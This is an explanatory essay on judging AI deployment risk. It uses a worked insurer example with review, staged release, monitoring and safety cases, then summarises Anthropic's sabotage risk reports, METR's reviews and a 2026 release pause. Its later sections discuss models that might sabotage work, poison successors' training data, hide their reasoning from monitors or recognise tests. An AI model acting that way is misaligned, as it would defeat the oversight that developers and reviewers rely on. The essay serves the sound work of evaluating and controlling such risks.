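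Human review is affordable if the insurer knows which replies to check. If all the false confirmations come from the 2% of requests about flood cover, employees have 20,000 replies a year to check. At three minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours, which costs far less than the $4 million in losses it would prevent.

The 80% catch rate is an estimate. A reviewer would see one false confirmation in every 4,000 flood replies, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare. The insurer could measure the catch rate by slipping false confirmations into the queue. If reviewers caught 40 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 66% to 90%, which corresponds to yearly losses between $500,000 and $1.7 million. Review won't work when a reply must go out within seconds, or when the reviewer cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

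### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, the insurer gives the assistant a small share of its traffic and expands only if nothing goes wrong. One month at 10% of traffic is about 8,300 requests. The chance that at least one of them produces the rare error is

1 − (1 − 1/200,000)⁸'³⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

The insurer would have to stay at 10% for six years to have a 95% chance of seeing the rare error. A month without seeing it is therefore almost no evidence that the error is absent.

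The month is still useful because it will reveal more frequent problems. About 83 common errors will turn up, and any error that occurs more than once in 2,800 requests will very probably appear. If a faulty prompt caused false confirmations in 1 of every 1,000 requests, the insurer could expect to see about eight. The requests also come from real customers, so they expose phrasings and topics that the testers did not think of. The stage also reduces the expected loss from the rare error that month to about $42,000, compared with $417,000 at full traffic.

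All this depends on someone noticing the errors. OpenAI first tried its sycophantic version of GPT-4o on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The insurer's customers are unlikely to report a false confirmation, so employees would have to read the early replies.

Monitoring continues this checking after full release. How much harm it can prevent depends on how soon the harm follows the error. If an employee finds a false confirmation within a week, the insurer can write to the customer to correct it, probably long before the next flood. In such cases, checking replies after they go out may work almost as well as checking them beforehand. When the assistant pays the wrong person or deletes a file, the harm is immediate, and monitoring can only help prevent similar errors later.

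Anthropic's search for its own security incidents illustrates what monitoring can miss. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. In August, staff found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

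The wider search found all four incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. A search with a 50% chance of spotting each one would find all four only about 6% of the time. But Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like, and an unfamiliar kind could be harder to spot. The January incident also went undetected for about seven months.

### A safety case for the assistant

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. It shows which step each piece of evidence supports, so a reviewer can see how the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong.

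Suppose the insurer will accept an expected loss of up to $1 million a year. It has tested 10,000 requests and found 100 common errors and no false confirmations. It has also introduced the cap and the human check. Its case could look like this.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The common error costs at most $240,000 a year | Sampled test | Real requests that differ from the test |
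| The assistant makes at most 300 false confirmations a year | The same test, with none found | A judge that misses them |
| Reviewers stop 80% of these | Trial with planted errors | Real errors that are harder to spot |
| Each one that gets through costs at most $10,000 | Legal advice and tests of the software limit | A confirmation that the software does not recognise as one |
| The first four steps remain true | Monitoring of requests, errors and model versions | Late reports and unannounced updates |

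On these figures, 60 false confirmations a year get through and cost $600,000 in total. Adding the cost of the common error brings this to $840,000, which is within the limit. The true figure in the example is only $210,000, but the insurer cannot know that.

The argument would fail at the third step if reviewers caught only 66% of false confirmations, the low end of the trial's interval, because the total would rise to about $1.26 million. The insurer could fix this by testing 20,000 requests instead of 10,000. If the larger test again found no false confirmations, the total would fall to about $750,000, even at the 66% catch rate. Without the cap, no feasible amount of extra testing would be enough.

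In this case, inspecting the model's internals helps most with the second step, by showing where to test. It doesn't supply any of the numbers. For example, if the supplier found that the model takes addresses from the wrong place, the insurer could add test requests from customers with several warehouses. Inspection would matter more in a case without a cap, because the argument would depend on the assistant almost never making the error.

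### When two kinds of evidence fail together

Like a second model, a second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose the insurer adds a software filter that also catches 80% of false confirmations. Together, the filter and the reviewers let through 4% of them if they miss errors independently, but 20% if they miss the same ones.

The filter and the reviewers would miss the same errors if both relied on an outdated copy of the policy. If the judge in the original test used that copy too, the test, the filter and the reviewers would all support the same wrong conclusion. Inspecting the model's internals avoids relying on a mistaken judge, but it can leave out the same inputs as the test. A probe that researchers fit to last year's requests may fail on an obsolete clause for the same reason as a test that draws on those requests.

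A spending limit enforced by the payment system works even if nobody recognises the error, unlike a limit that depends on software detecting the words "you are covered".

### How Anthropic judges its own models

Developers of the most capable models have to assess risks with no cap on the possible harm. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. They called the document a "risk report" because it described the existing level of risk and did not argue that the risk met an acceptance criterion set in advance.

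METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the drafts together with unpublished evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarises the argument. It considers nine ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and makes three general claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
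- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

Sampled tests mainly showed what the model could not do. This mattered because a model that makes clear errors on long tasks is unlikely to carry out an elaborate plan. Anthropic also drew on an alignment audit, experiments with model organisms, the behaviour of released models, similarity to earlier models, and its safeguards. METR thought the report should make clearer which of these were critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion.

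METR agreed that the risk was low but doubted part of the second claim. A model might act on a simple bad goal, or recognise a test, without writing any reasoning about it. Anthropic's assessments of the model's behaviour and of the monitoring both relied on the model being unable to hide its reasoning, so a mistake about that would weaken both. METR considered significant hidden reasoning unlikely, given experience with earlier models and this model's limited abilities.

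That reassurance weakened in 2026 as the models improved. In February Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The company had promised such reports for all frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its safety policy would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of their capabilities. METR (2026) reviewed the report and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic rated the risk from its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models, and concluded that it had to speed up its work on reducing risks.

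In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. To judge that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, it also needed past trends and some information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied primarily on what it knew of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It used its own tests only as a complement.

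Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round its oversight. This claim matters because an absence of observed misbehaviour is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that this claim may be wrong and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

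According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for risks from automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, and its best task-based tests for those risks had saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse.

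### Outside criticism of the risk reports

METR's reviewers have generally accepted Anthropic's conclusions while criticising how it reached them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the October review of the misalignment section questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

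METR had much more access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

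*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private one added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Both versions may be accurate, but the public one does not show how close the estimate was to two.

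In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive acknowledged this problem with the company's long risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An outside reviewer who relies on the same information can find faults in the reasoning but may miss what the company missed. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence that the conclusions follow from what Anthropic knows, but weaker evidence that Anthropic knows enough.

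### The November 2026 pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main purpose was to gain time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said the delay was proactive and not prompted by a security incident.

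Amodei's reasons do not include a failed test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. When the possible harm has no cap, holding a model back is the closest thing left to a limit on damage. Doing so is also compatible with the "low" rating in August, which applied to models that existed in July.

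A pause on general release does not stop a company from using a model internally. Anthropic will therefore try a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to improve later models. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The wait resembles a staged release, and its value will depend on what the company checks during it.

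Nolan also reports that Anthropic may extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. That leaves the decision to the company. Mowshowitz relays a criticism that the current version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That flexibility allowed Anthropic to pause without waiting for a threshold, but it would also allow the company to resume without meeting one.

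In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. On that view, six weeks is far too short to produce the missing evidence.

### Reporting verification coverage

A company can publish high test scores without revealing whether anyone would notice or correct the system's errors. Konrad and colleagues propose reporting "verification coverage" alongside capability scores. This measure records whether six safeguards are present and adequately documented for a particular use.

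| Component | What the insurer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How many real requests fall within the approved use |
| Verifier strength | A way to check replies, such as the contract database |
| Monitoring maturity | A statistically valid plan for detecting failures and changes |
| Accountability clarity | A named party responsible for the assistant |
| Contestability | A way for customers to get reasons and appeal |
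| Revocation readiness | Thresholds for withdrawing the assistant, and someone to decide |

Each component vᵢ scores 1 if it is in place and 0 if it is not. The overall result for a deployment d is the lowest score:

VC(d) = minᵢ vᵢ(d)

An insurer with five of the six would average 0.83 but score 0, and could not launch until it had the sixth. With a score of 1, the institution in charge may consider approval but does not have to grant it.

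The rule would expose a weakness in medicine, where regulators define a device's approved use well but often know little about its later performance. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The documents for only 62 of them (9%) included a forward-looking study of performance after release.

One objection is that such a score creates false precision. They reply that publishing all six components keeps the weak ones visible, and that a developer cannot make up for a missing safeguard by strengthening another. This addresses the problem with averages, but the scores themselves still depend on someone deciding how good a safeguard must be to earn a 1. A plan to watch 10% of traffic for a month might qualify as monitoring, and it would be statistically valid for the $20 error but nearly useless for the $1 million one. The insurer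 would have to state which error the plan is meant to detect and how likely it is to do so.

The score also applies to only one use of a model, so it doesn't fit well on a leaderboard that ranks models. None of the six components measures how much damage an error can do, so two insurers could have identical profiles even if one had capped its losses at $10,000 per error and the other had no cap.
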